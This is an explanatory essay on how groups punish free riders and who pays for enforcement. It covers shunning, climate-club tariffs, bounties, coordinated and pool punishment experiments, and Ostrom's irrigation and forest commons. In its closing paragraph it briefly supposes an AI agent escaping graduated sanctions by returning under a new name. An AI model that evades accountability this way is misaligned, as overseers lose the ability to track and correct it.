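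Suppose helping costs 1 token and is worth 3 to the person in need. In a group of nine shunners and one free rider, the free rider misses out on 27 tokens each time he needs help. That is as much as nine punishers took from a defector in the earlier example, but each punisher spent a token, while each shunner saves one. A second-order free rider here would be someone who contributes but keeps helping the free rider, and who therefore ends up a token behind the shunners.

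A shunner who refuses help looks just like a miser. If people hold every refusal against the refuser, a shunner saves 1 token now and loses several times as much when next in need. Observers therefore have to know whom the shunner refused and what that person had done. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that observers know this and that refusing a free rider doesn't harm a shunner's reputation. Shunning is then stable once it is common. But it can't get started in a population where people help one another regardless of who contributed to the group project, because a lone shunner would be refusing people whom everyone else considers deserving.

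Manfred Milinski and his colleagues found in 2002 that students who alternated between a public goods game and a game of helping one another kept contributing generously. Contributions fell quickly to zero when the students expected no more rounds of helping.

Keeping track of reputations takes effort, and even a little effort can undo the arrangement. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) models people who help those with a good reputation, fine those with a bad one, and think badly of anyone who helps the disreputable. If following this rule takes any effort, people who help everyone displace those who follow it, because once the defectors are gone, both groups help everyone but only the rule-followers spend effort tracking reputations. The three-strategy model has the same drift problem, but there it comes from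 the burden of fining.

Sasaki and Uchida's remedy is an additional rule that anyone who has just received help must help the next person, whatever that person's reputation. Some defectors then survive, which is useful because people who help indiscriminately get a bad reputation only if there are defectors for them to help. Without fines, the share of people who follow the rule is (b − 2c)/(b − c), where b is the value of a favour and c its cost. Half the population follows it when a favour is worth three times its cost, and nobody does when it is worth twice its cost or less. The model assumes that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation and makes no mistakes, which is a demanding assumption for a large group.

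People do withhold help outside the laboratory, but Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) found in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* that people were no more likely to withhold help after a serious violation than after a minor one.

### Climate clubs

A tariff can also hurt its target while benefiting the country that imposes it. No world authority can fine countries for free-riding on one another's emission cuts, so *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes using such tariffs instead. Club members would keep their carbon price above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members.

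Members could gain from punishing in the same way that a large country can gain from a tariff. Suppose the country imports 100 units of a good at 10 dollars each, makes none itself, and imposes a tariff of 1 dollar per unit. Foreign sellers don't want to lose such a big customer, so they cut their price to 9.60. Buyers now pay 10.60 and buy 95 units. They are about 58 dollars worse off, but their government collects 95 dollars, which leaves the country about 37 dollars ahead. The sellers lose 39 dollars. Members wouldn't need to be altruists to impose a fine with these proportions.

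Nordhaus simulated the choices of fifteen regions. No large club was stable without penalties, but most regions did best by joining when there were modest tariffs and a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne. Higher carbon prices were harder to sustain, since at some point paying the tariff is cheaper than cutting emissions.

The gain depends on the size of the market. Foreign sellers will not lower their prices for a small country, so its own buyers pay the full tariff and it loses by taking part in the penalty. Small members therefore still face the second-order problem. Large members gain only if the other side does not retaliate with its own tariffs. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but countries would then have to enforce that rule too. When a penalty is profitable, countries are also tempted to impose it on others that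 have done nothing to deserve it.

### Bounties

When punishing isn't profitable in itself, a group can fund it by offering a reward for each violator caught. Suppose checking on someone costs 1 and catching a violator pays 50. If a share v of people break the rule, a check brings in 50v on average, so checking is profitable only when v is above 2 per cent. If deterrence pushes violations below that level, the rewards no longer cover the cost of checking, so people stop checking and violations rise until it is profitable again. Village guards paid only out of fines face the same limit, and so would anyone hunting misbehaving AI agents for a bounty.

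Heavier penalties do not lower the 2 per cent violation rate. If breaking the rule is worth 10 to the violator and the penalty is 100, people break the rule when the chance of a check is below 10 per cent. Checkers check when violations are above 2 per cent, so behaviour settles around those two figures. If the penalty doubles to 200, a 5 per cent chance of a check is enough to deter people, so checkers do half as much work and violations stay at 2 per cent. Doubling the bounty to 100 would bring violations down to 1 per cent. Real people respond less precisely, but the calculation suggests that money should go to bounties.

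Blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain without a central authority, have run into this problem. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum in its early years, operators called miners competed to add the next batch of transactions and earned a reward for each batch they added. They were also supposed to check each other's batches, but earned nothing for doing so. In 2015, Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma. A miner who stops to check a complicated batch falls behind in the race for the next reward, while a miner who skips the check rarely loses anything by it, because nearly all batches are valid. That July, about half of Bitcoin's mining power was working without full checks when a miner produced an invalid batch. Other miners built on it, and several lost their rewards.

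Teutsch and Christian Reitwiessner later designed a system called Truebit that plants errors and pays a jackpot to whoever finds one, so that checkers always have something to look for. With the earlier figures, planting an error in one item out of fifty and paying a jackpot of 50 would be just enough to keep one checker at work. But the jackpots would then average 1 per item, which is exactly the cost of checking, and somebody still has to fund them.

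Whistleblowers often come across fraud in the course of ordinary work, as an accountant might, so a reward can still bring in reports when fraud is rare. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above 1 million dollars. In American health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. In a 2010 study of American corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

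For an employee, the main harm from reporting fraud comes afterward, when many lose their jobs and struggle to find another. A large enough reward can make up for that, but the employee receives it only if the government investigates the tip, proves the fraud and collects the penalty.

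## Sharing the cost through joint action and common funds

An employee who reports fraud alone is the only target for the employer's retaliation. If ten colleagues report it together, each runs a smaller risk, because the employer cannot easily dismiss them all. People who punish free riders can share the work and the danger in the same way, provided each can count on the others to join in.

### Punishing only when enough others will

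In the three-strategy model, a punisher fines every defector in the group, even when everyone else defects. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, object that real people are more careful. Anthropologists report that people gossip first, find out who else is angry, and hold back unless most of the group approves. The Turkana, for instance, expect a warrior to consult a coward's age-mates before the coward is beaten.

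Their model draws groups of 18 at random from a large population, and each group lasts 25 rounds on average. At the start, members who are willing to punish can give up some of their payoff to signal it. Everyone then decides whether to contribute. With a quorum of four, punishers contribute and jointly punish non-contributors only if they see at least three other signals; otherwise they do neither. In later rounds nobody signals, and punishers decide whether to act based on how many people joined in the punishment in the previous round. The other members now contribute too, because they have seen free riders punished. About 10 per cent of members still fail to contribute in any given round, by mistake or because it is unusually hard for them.

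Punishing one target costs each punisher k/m^a, where m is the number of punishers and a is greater than one. Together they pay k/m^(a−1), so the total falls as more people join in. The reasoning is that a badly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set a at 2 and k at one and a half times the cost of contributing. If contributing costs 1, the figures for a group of 18 are:

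| Punishers | Each pays per target | All pay per target | Each pays to punish all the others once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.2 |

Suppose each contribution is worth 2 to the group. Once nearly everyone contributes, each member gains a little under 1 per round. Two punishers would each lose 6 getting the other sixteen to contribute, and then about 0.6 per round punishing the remaining failures to contribute, so they would get almost nothing back. Four punishers would each lose 1.3 at the start and less than 0.2 per round afterwards. In this case, punishers can persist only if they insist on a quorum of at least four.

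In any group with more punishers than it needs, members who never punish do better than punishers. But if a group needs four punishers and has exactly four, a punisher who stops ends the group's cooperation and loses his own benefit from it. When punishers are very common, few groups have exactly the number they need, so the share of punishers falls. As it falls, more groups only just reach the quorum, and punishing becomes worthwhile again. The population settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers, much as it does when punishing is a volunteer's dilemma. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles tested this by replacing the members who contributed only after being fined with second-order free riders, who contribute whenever enough others signal but never punish. The share of punishers hardly changed.

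A lone punisher in a group of defectors no longer wastes 25.5 on fines but still loses 1.5 on the signal, so punishers can't spread from very small numbers if groups form at random. They can if group members are slightly related, about as much as people in foraging bands, and if a contribution gives the group four times what it costs the contributor. Even then, the quorum must be no larger than four, because a larger one is too rarely met.

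The model depends on two assumptions about costs. The first is that the total cost of punishing a target falls as more people punish. Without it, punishment would be stable only when a much larger share of the population was already punishing. The second is that the signal is costly. Otherwise, people would promise to punish, benefit from the cooperation their promise helped bring about, and leave the punishing to others. Ordinary talk costs far less than one and a half contributions, so a real group would need some other reason to believe its members' promises.

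Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested joint punishment in a game where no single player could deter a free rider. Ten students could each put up to 50 cents per round into a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared out. If nine contributed everything, the tenth gained 40 cents by contributing nothing. Each punisher took 10 cents from every free rider, so four punishers were needed to cancel the gain. Players chose whether to punish before they saw the round's contributions, and punishers paid the fee even if no one had held back. Players could also write anonymous messages, which the experimenter read aloud.

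After ten rounds a new group took over. In the first experiment, with 720 students, each group left written advice for the next. In the second, with 830, some players came back to play with the newcomers. The fee stayed the same within a series, except that one series in the second experiment began with two groups that could punish for free, and two others ended with two such groups. The last three groups under each condition averaged 8.2 punishers out of ten when punishing was free, 4.2 when it cost 1 cent, 1.0 at 2 cents and 2.6 at 5 cents.

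In all four series with a fee of 1 cent, the number of punishers first fell and then recovered to roughly the number needed. Different people punished in different rounds, so the groups had not left the job to the same four people. Earnings were sometimes lower when punishment was free than when it cost 1 cent, because eight punishers took 80 cents from a free rider when 40 would have been enough.

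A restored contribution brings every player 10 cents per round, so even a selfish player who knew that exactly three others would punish should have paid the 5-cent fee. But players seldom know this. The fee is wasted if only two others punish and unnecessary if four do. Encouragement seems to help once more than one person offers it. In the second experiment, 38 per cent of newcomers punished when two returning players urged them to, compared with 14 per cent when one did, which was no more than when nobody did. The averages for the 2-cent and 5-cent fees are rough, because only three of the study's eleven series of groups used each fee.

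### Agreeing on what counts as an offence

Players in these games all know what a free rider is. Outside the laboratory, people may be willing to act together but disagree about whether anyone has done wrong. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argued in 2012 that law can coordinate them even if there are no police to enforce it.

Hadfield and Weingast's model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller sometimes gets a chance to gain by cheating one of them. If both buyers stop buying for one period, he loses more than he gained, so the threat of a joint boycott deters him. But each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating. One may need a delivery on the exact day, while the other wouldn't mind if it came a week late. Neither can check the other's complaints, and the seller can't predict them. The model therefore adds an institution, such as a guild or the village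 elders, that rules publicly on whether the seller's conduct was wrongful. It can't punish him itself, but both buyers boycott him after a ruling against him, whichever of them he cheated.

A buyer who has not been cheated still has a reason to join a boycott of the seller. If the buyer stayed out, the other buyer and the seller would conclude that this buyer no longer finds the rules worth defending. They would expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller would cheat both buyers whenever he could.

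Suppose the goods are worth 10 to the buyer and cost 7, and an undeterred seller delivers something worthless 10 per cent of the time. The buyer then gains 2 per period on average, so boycotting for one period costs 2. If the public rules prohibit half of what this buyer regards as cheating, deterrence is worth 0.5 per period, and the boycott pays for itself after four periods. If they prohibit only a tenth of it, it takes twenty periods. People will therefore help to enforce rules for others only if those rules also protect them often enough. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal systems tend to be general, stable and open to new kinds of complaint. A public ruling should also make people less likely to punish someone innocent, which Turkana respondents condemned more strongly than failing to punish.

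In this argument, second-order free riding disappears because every buyer is indispensable. With a hundred buyers, a boycott by 99 would hurt the seller almost as much as a boycott by all of them, and the others would have little reason to give up on the rules over one absence, so any one buyer could leave the boycott to the rest. A shared definition of wrongdoing lets people know when to act and against whom, but in a large group they may still need a reason to take part. Hadfield and Weingast also set out only to prove that such an order can last. They don't explain how it begins or who pays to run the institution that makes the rulings.

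### Paying for punishment in advance

A group can instead collect money beforehand to pay an enforcer to do the punishing. This is called pool punishment, and a tax-funded police force is a familiar example. Members no longer have to confront anyone, but each still gains by letting the others pay.

In Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, Japanese participants could pay into a fund that fined whoever contributed least to the public good. Those who trusted others least contributed least to the public good when there was no fund, but they paid more into the fund than trusting participants did. Yamagishi argued that many of them had held back because they expected others to, and were willing to pay for a fund that would make everybody contribute. The experiment separates willingness to enforce a rule from willingness to follow it, as Oliver and Heckathorn did in theory.

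Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four Americans and got the same main results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there was no fund. He had also predicted a difference in how much the two nationalities would pay into the fund, but found none.

Peer punishers spend resources only when there is someone to punish, but a fund has to pay its enforcer even when nobody breaks the rule, which is wasteful. Karl Sigmund and three colleagues showed in 2010 that this expense can help expose second-order free riders. Under peer punishment, nobody can identify them once the defectors have gone. Members of a fund have to pay in every round, so anyone who doesn't pay is visible even if everybody contributes to the public good. The enforcer can then fine the non-payers along with the defectors.

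The enforcer paid from the common fund punishes both people who don't contribute to the public good and people who don't pay into the fund. This ends the regress of punishments for failing to punish. Under peer punishment, fining a neighbour who failed to punish is a separate act that others may shirk. With a fund, contributors have already paid to have non-contributors punished, so there is no further act to shirk.

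In Sigmund's model, people can pay into a punishment fund, punish peers themselves, contribute without punishing, defect or stay out of the project. If the fund fines only defectors, hardly anyone pays into it, and peer punishment is more common. If it also fines non-payers, paying into the fund becomes the dominant choice, although everyone would earn more under peer punishment.

### Fining people who don't pay

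Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested these predictions with 100 people in groups of five. In each round, players could stay out and receive 40 cents, or take part and decide whether to contribute 50 cents. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 3.1 and divided the result among those taking part. Six groups could use peer punishment, six could pay 50 cents per round into a "police" fund, and eight could do both. Players had to decide whether to pay into the fund before they knew who had contributed, but they could find out before punishing anyone themselves.

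Every player who paid into the fund added 1 euro to the fine for each offender. Since a player in a full group gained only 19 cents by not contributing, one payer was enough to deter free riding, and the other four could leave the payment to that player. For the first ten rounds of the main game, only free riders faced fines. For the last fifteen, players who contributed without paying for punishment faced the same fines. In those rounds, if four members paid into the fund, the fifth saved 50 cents by not paying but was fined 4 euros.

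Few players paid into the fund when it fined only free riders, but most did once it also fined non-payers. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid into the fund in 83 per cent of rounds when it was the only kind of punishment, and in 87.5 per cent when peer punishment was also available. Peer punishment almost disappeared from the groups that had both. In groups with peer punishment alone, a majority punished in 27 per cent of rounds, but this understates how many were willing to, because there was often nobody to punish.

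Sigmund's model predicted that players would favour peer punishment when only free riders faced fines, but those who could choose between peer punishment and the fund used the fund slightly more. Boyu Zhang and colleagues tested the same model in another experiment, published in 2014. In their groups too, funds became established only when non-payers faced fines, and peer punishment lasted better than the model had predicted.

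It is hard to tell from the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues whether people prefer a fund, because the experimenters imposed the fines on non-payers. Players may have paid 50 cents into the fund only to avoid losing 4 euros. In the groups with only a fund, earnings also fell by about a third after the fines for non-payers began.

In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) therefore let people choose whether to have such fines. They recruited 125 students in Kiel, again in groups of five and with the same public good, but changed the tax so that payers split the fund's nearly fixed total cost. Someone who paid alone owed 50 cents, while five payers owed about 15 cents each. If at least one person paid, every free rider lost 1 euro. Players learned whether the fund existed before they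 decided whether to contribute to the public good.

When the fund didn't fine non-payers, paying was a volunteer's dilemma. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that selfish players would each pay 26 per cent of the time, so that a group of five would have a fund in 77 per cent of rounds. In the experiment, 61 per cent of players contributed to the public good under these rules and 96.5 per cent did when non-payers also faced fines. Earnings rose as well, whereas they had fallen in the earlier experiment. The difference in taxes probably explains most of this:

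| | Every payer owes 50 cents | Payers split the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per person when all five pay | €0.50 | €0.15 |
| Earnings per round if all contribute and pay | €0.55 | €0.90 |
| Actual earnings when non-payers face fines | about €0.51 | €0.86 |
| Effect of the fines on earnings | down by about a third | up by more than a third |

Under the first tax, a group that behaves perfectly earns only 15 cents more per person than people who stay out. Traulsen and colleagues chose this tax to see whether players would prefer the stable arrangement or the profitable one. So neither experiment shows whether funds in general make people better off, which depends on how much an enforcer costs and whether that cost grows with the number of people paying.

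After twenty rounds of practice with both rules, the students chose between them for fifteen more. In ten groups, each player chose a rule every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. Eight of these groups started with a majority against fining non-payers, even though all ten had earned more with such fines. Many players said afterwards that they had hoped everyone would play fair and nobody would need a fund. Some learned that this would not happen, and the share choosing fines for non-payers rose from 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five.

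The other fifteen groups held one secret ballot that bound everybody for all fifteen rounds. Twelve of them voted to fine non-payers. The fifteen groups earned 86 cents per player per round, versus 64 cents in the groups where players chose for themselves. A voter who supports the fines gives up the chance to dodge the tax but also takes it away from four other people, while a player who moves to the stricter community binds only herself. Deciding for all fifteen rounds may also have made people think further ahead. Because the experiment changed both things at once, it can't show which mattered more.

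Only one of the 25 groups did without fines for non-payers and still had everybody contributing for all fifteen rounds with no taxes.

### Whom the enforcer punishes first

An enforcer with little money has to decide whom to punish first. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, expected that starting with first-order free riders would fail, even though the fund's purpose is to get them to contribute. They reasoned that a fund that never got round to punishing people who didn't pay into it would soon run out of money.

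A fund that punishes only non-payers works differently from an ordinary public good. Suppose four people can each pay one token into a fund, and for every token it holds, the fund takes one token from the non-payers, split equally among them. If the other three have paid, the fourth saves one token by refusing but is fined three. If only one person has paid, the three non-payers lose a third of a token each, which is less than the token they save by refusing. Each person therefore does best by doing what most of the others do. Both everyone paying and nobody paying are stable outcomes, but paying is the safer choice because it rules out a fine.

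In the experiment, groups of four played fifteen rounds of the game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Players also received 9 tokens per round that they could keep or pay into the fund. The fund took everything from the worst offender, then from the next worst, until it ran out. It followed one of four rules: punish only low contributors, punish only those who paid little into the fund, or punish both groups, starting with either one.

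When each token in the fund removed one token from an offender, contributions were high only in groups that punished non-payers before low contributors. Groups that punished low contributors first had little left for non-payers, and support for their funds steadily declined. When each token removed three, the order no longer mattered, because the fund could afford to punish both. But groups that punished only low contributors still paid less into the fund and contributed less than groups that also punished non-payers.

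The groups that punished non-payers first ended up no richer, because they kept paying into the fund after everyone had started to contribute to the public good, which used up the gain. Groups that punished only non-payers paid into the fund just as reliably but contributed little to the public good. The result resembled a protection racket, in which people pay the enforcer to leave them alone and get nothing else in return.

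The fund in that experiment was a computer program with a fixed rule. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) used a person instead. Each group had five followers, who could contribute 100 tokens to a public good and pay 20 to a leader. The leader could spend 20 tokens to take 40 from any follower, and kept whatever was not spent. In 27 groups the leader had 20 tokens per round plus whatever the followers paid, while in 18 the experimenters gave the leader 120, as much as a leader with five paying followers would have had.

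The leaders with guaranteed money punished less, since they lost every token they spent and followers could not reward them. None of their groups reached an average contribution above 80 per cent. Eight of the 27 groups that paid their own leader passed that level, but many others did badly, and the average contribution was not significantly higher.

How a group did seems to have depended on whom its leader punished. Ten leaders punished both followers who didn't contribute to the public good and followers who didn't pay the leader. Their groups contributed the most, and both leader and followers did well. Seven leaders punished only those who didn't contribute. Followers stopped supporting these leaders, who then had too little money to punish anybody effectively. Another five punished only those who didn't pay them. These leaders earned about as much as those who punished both, but their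 followers earned less. The earnings gap between leader and follower averaged 43 tokens per round in these groups, compared with 5 in the groups whose leaders punished both.

Ozono and colleagues sorted the leaders into types after the fact, and a leader may have found it easier to punish well in a group that was already cooperative. But a selfish leader in this game had no financial reason to govern well rather than extort the followers. The followers couldn't replace their leader or leave, and could influence the leader only by withholding the 20 tokens, at the risk of a fine.

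### Does a fund solve the problem or move it?

Someone has to keep such a leader honest, for instance by following the news and voting corrupt officials out. This work takes time, and everyone benefits whether or not they take part. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2019), in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, argue that experiments which let people vote for a fund at no cost have left this work out.

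They put it back in with 480 participants in sessions of 24. Before each of fifteen rounds, players spent 40 seconds solving small puzzles. Solving a "private" puzzle earned them points, and solving a "civic" one helped bring in an automatic penalty for free riding. If players solved ten civic puzzles or fewer, there was no penalty that round. Each one after the tenth raised the chance of a penalty by a thirtieth, until it was certain at forty. Players then divided tokens between their own business and the public sector. With the penalty and full compliance, each could earn 258 points, compared with 100 if nobody funded the public sector.

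A civic puzzle in the middle range therefore raises each player's expected earnings by about 158/30, or 5.3 points. The player who solves it gives up 10 points in one version of the experiment and 22 in the other. The other 23 players each receive the same 5.3 points without solving it, so the group gains about 126 points in total. This is again a public goods game, with a marginal per-capita return of 0.53 in the first version and 0.24 in the second.

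The fund has moved the problem but also made it much smaller. Without the penalty, a player who keeps everything while the others fund the public sector gains 121 points. With the cheaper puzzles, a player who skips two civic ones gains only about 9 points, after allowing for the lower chance of having a penalty. People may well give up 9 points for the common good even if they would never give up 121. Kamei and colleagues call this leverage, and compare it to citizens who would not voluntarily hand over a third of their income but will spend an hour voting for a government that collects it.

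The results support them when the sacrifice is small. With the puzzles that required less sacrifice, players did a lot of civic work, and the amount did not decline over the rounds as contributions to an ordinary public good do. Players also did more when they were in a group of six who could see and rate one another's civic work. Such ratings are a mild form of second-order punishment and require almost no sacrifice from the person giving them.

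Once players had brought in the penalty, though, it took effect automatically. Real enforcers may ignore free riding or take bribes, and punishing is unpleasant or dangerous for them too. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) ask what would make a selfish enforcer punish free riders. They compare specialised enforcement with community enforcement, in which people respond to a free rider by withdrawing their own cooperation.

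In one model, producers work for one another's benefit, and enforcers can punish a producer who shirks, at some loss to themselves. Enforcers also benefit from the producers' work, or live on taxes from it. If an enforcer fails to punish a shirker, all the producers stop cooperating for good, and the enforcer no longer gains from their work. When enforcers can punish effectively, cooperation is highest if they punish a shirker once, as hard as they are willing to, and everybody then goes back to work.

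Having the community punish the shirker as well reduces the enforcer's reward for punishing him. Suppose an enforcer looks a year ahead and gets 10 per month from the producers' cooperation. He would give up as much as 120 to preserve it. If the producers also stopped cooperating for three months after every offence, he could expect only 90 and would punish less severely. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that combining community punishment with punishment by enforcers makes sense only when enforcers are fairly ineffective. A group can then do best by also excluding the shirker for a while, or by making him work harder than the others in the next round.

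Specialised enforcers also make cooperation less vulnerable to mistakes. If everyone stops cooperating whenever someone shirks, a single mistake can end cooperation altogether. With enforcers, it takes two mistakes, one by a producer and another by the enforcer who should have punished the producer.

In this model, the regress ends without anyone having to punish the enforcer at a loss. The last sanction is to stop contributing, which a selfish person will gladly do if they expect everyone else to stop. But this sanction is extreme, because it hurts the producers as much as the enforcer. The basic version also assumes that everyone sees everyone else's actions. The threat can discipline an enforcer only if people find out when he has ignored a violation, which is easier in a village that hires its own guard than in a large country.

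## Graduated sanctions and monitoring in shared resources

Some villages have hired and supervised their own guards for centuries, and a few kept written records of the fines. The best-known examples come from people who share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a forest, a pasture or an irrigation system. Keeping people away from such a resource is hard, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. A flood wall, by contrast, can protect one house without using up the protection for others. The typical free rider on a common-pool resource takes too much, rather than contributing too little as in a public goods game.

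Users can agree on limits, but a farmer whose crop is dying may save it by taking water out of turn. Somebody then has to catch and penalize the farmer, which raises the second-order problem again. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described what the theory predicts. If nobody monitors, nobody can trust a promise to keep the rules, so there is little point in proposing any. Yet farmers in eastern Spain had been making and enforcing their own irrigation rules for at least 550 years, without an outside authority doing the daily enforcement. Ostrom concluded that monitoring one's neighbours must be less burdensome than the theory assumed, more rewarding, or both.

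### Waiting for water in Valencia

Near Valencia, where most farms are smaller than a hectare, farmers along each canal usually take water in turn, starting at the head of the canal. During a turn, a farmer may use as much as the crops need but may not waste any. Anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round, so farmers work close to the canal as their turn approaches. From there they can easily see what the farmer ahead of them is doing.

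When farmers take turns irrigating, the one using the water wants to continue longer and the next wants to start early. Each prevents the other from cheating by being there. Ostrom describes this monitoring as a by-product of using the water, because both farmers would be at the canal anyway.

In nearby Murcia and Orihuela, farmers get water for a fixed period instead. If one farmer keeps a gate open ten minutes too long, the next loses ten minutes of water. The loss falls mainly on that one person, however many farmers share the canal, whereas everyone in the forty-player game shared the return from a restored contribution. The person who loses water is also usually close enough to object.

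Neighbours can't watch the whole canal, so the farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol it. In Valencia the ditch-riders answer to an elected official called the syndic, who must farm land on the same canal and can lose the job for sharing out the water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic can take it to a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The court hears cases without lawyers and decides them on the spot.

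Two books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. The historian Thomas Glick found 441 fines in the book for 1443 and 499 in the one for 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules permitted high fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most, depending on the offence, the state of the economy and probably what they could afford. A third of each fine went to the accuser. That can't have been much of a reward, so farmers who accused a neighbour were probably more interested in protecting their water.

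Ostrom used these records to estimate how often people stole water. Castellón had roughly 1,000 households, and if each waited two weeks between turns, they had about 25,000 chances to steal in a year. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8 per cent of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only about 3 per cent. Two thirds of the people fined in a given year appear only once in that year's book. Some may have stopped stealing, and others may have stolen again without being caught.

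### Fines paid in sake

According to research by Margaret McKean that Ostrom draws on, villages in Japan made violations easy to see by opening their shared mountain land only on certain days, when households could collect fodder, timber or thatch. Anybody found there on another day was breaking the rules, so a guard didn't have to measure how much they had taken.

Most of these villages hired "detectives" who patrolled daily in pairs on horseback. In some places it was among the most prestigious jobs a young man could have, while in others all eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anyone report a violation. Patrolling took up a detective's working day, but he could demand cash and sake from an occasional offender and keep both. The village kept the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay to get back any tools or horses. Penalties were much higher for serious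 offences or for people who refused to make amends, with ostracism and banishment as last resorts.

A guard who lives on fines earns little when everyone obeys, which is the general problem with bounties. The detectives earned the most just before opening day, when impatient villagers entered the commons early. Catching an offender also brought them prestige, according to Ostrom. Where the job rotated, men had to take their turn whatever they earned. The villagers knew about and approved of the custom of giving detectives sake, though it can look like a bribe, and they could dismiss a detective who neglected his duties.

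Irrigation societies in the Philippines, called *zanjeras*, compensated their officials with the use of plots at the tail end of the canal, which the water reaches last. If neighbours upstream took too much, an official's field would be dry. Officials therefore benefited when people kept the rules, unlike enforcers rewarded with fines, who benefit when people break them.

The Japanese guards punished some violations more leniently than others. One detective found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, on closed land cutting poles for their vegetable trellises. They thought the village headman had set the opening day so late that they would lose their crops. Their fine was a donation to the village school. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in another village stole wood at night, and inspectors who saw it kept quiet because they felt sorry for the thieves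 and expected the hardship to pass. Under a metanorm, those inspectors would have deserved punishment themselves, but the forest survived.

Villagers were much stricter where one violation could ruin other people. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, both the guards and the other farmers were tempted to break the dikes and steal water. All the adult men patrolled every night and watched one another until the emergency was over, so none of them could leave the work to others.

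### Ostrom's design principles

From cases like these, Ostrom drew eight "design principles" that she thought helped to explain why such arrangements last:

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Japanese villages gave rights to a recorded list of households |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Alicante, which has a reservoir, auctions hours of water, while Valencia rotates turns |
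| Users can help change the rules | Valencia's farmers meet every two or three years and elect their officials |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Farmers watch the ditch-riders they pay |
| Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or more serious violations | Penalties in Japan ran from cash and sake to banishment |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets every week |
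| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Officials recognise rules that local fishers have made |
| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Seven canals near Valencia run their own affairs and coordinate in droughts |

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. The principles depend on one another. For example, a ditch-rider can safely be lenient if a court can quickly settle disputes about what happened.

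### What a small first penalty changes

In the forty-player game, a punisher could lose far less by imposing a small fine than a large one. A free rider gains 19.2 tokens a round, and a fine large enough to cancel this gain costs the punisher 6.4. In the experiment by Nikiforakis, strangers also retaliated against a quarter of fines, often with a fine of the same size. If every retaliation matched the original fine, the punisher would lose another 4.8 tokens on average, for a total of 11.2. A fine of 3 tokens would cost 1 to impose and 0.75 in expected retaliation, for a total of 1.75. The punisher gets back 0.8 tokens for each round in which the free rider contributes again, so a lone punisher would need fourteen such rounds to recover the cost of the large fine but only three for the small one.

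A fine of 3 tokens leaves the free rider 16.2 tokens ahead, so a selfish player would pay it and keep free riding. Small penalties alone can therefore work only on people who are mostly willing to keep the rules.

Ostrom thought that most users would follow the rules as long as others did. She called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she borrowed from Margaret Levi, who used it for taxpayers who are willing to pay as long as others do and the state catches those who don't. A farmer like this may still steal water in a desperate week. Being caught stops the theft and damages the farmer's reputation. It also shows the farmer that other thieves would probably be caught, so most neighbours must be obeying the rules. A fine of a few pennies may be enough of a reminder, whereas a heavy fine could cause lasting resentment.

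According to Ostrom, people who monitor others gain useful information. Those who will keep the rules only if others do need to know whether others are keeping them, and they can find out by monitoring. She considered this a private benefit that earlier theories had missed. But it isn't entirely private, because in her own account guards and neighbours tell everyone whom they have caught, so a farmer could stay at home and hear the news from others. The information is more likely to keep people watching when they are already at the canal than to make them go out on patrol.

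### What rising penalties add

Higher penalties for repeat offenders deter people who would willingly pay a small fine every time. Suppose breaking a rule brings 12 tokens and the chance of being caught is one half. A fixed fine has to exceed 24 tokens to deter a selfish user. If the first fine is 3 tokens and every later one is above 24, a selfish user breaks the rule until the first fine, which takes two violations on average. This user gains an average of 24 tokens, pays 3, and then stops.

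Each selfish user can therefore commit one series of violations with only light penalties. This may not matter much in a village where the same families stay for generations, but it matters more if newcomers keep arriving or if offenders can return under a new name, as an AI agent might. Graduated sanctions also require somebody to remember who has offended before.

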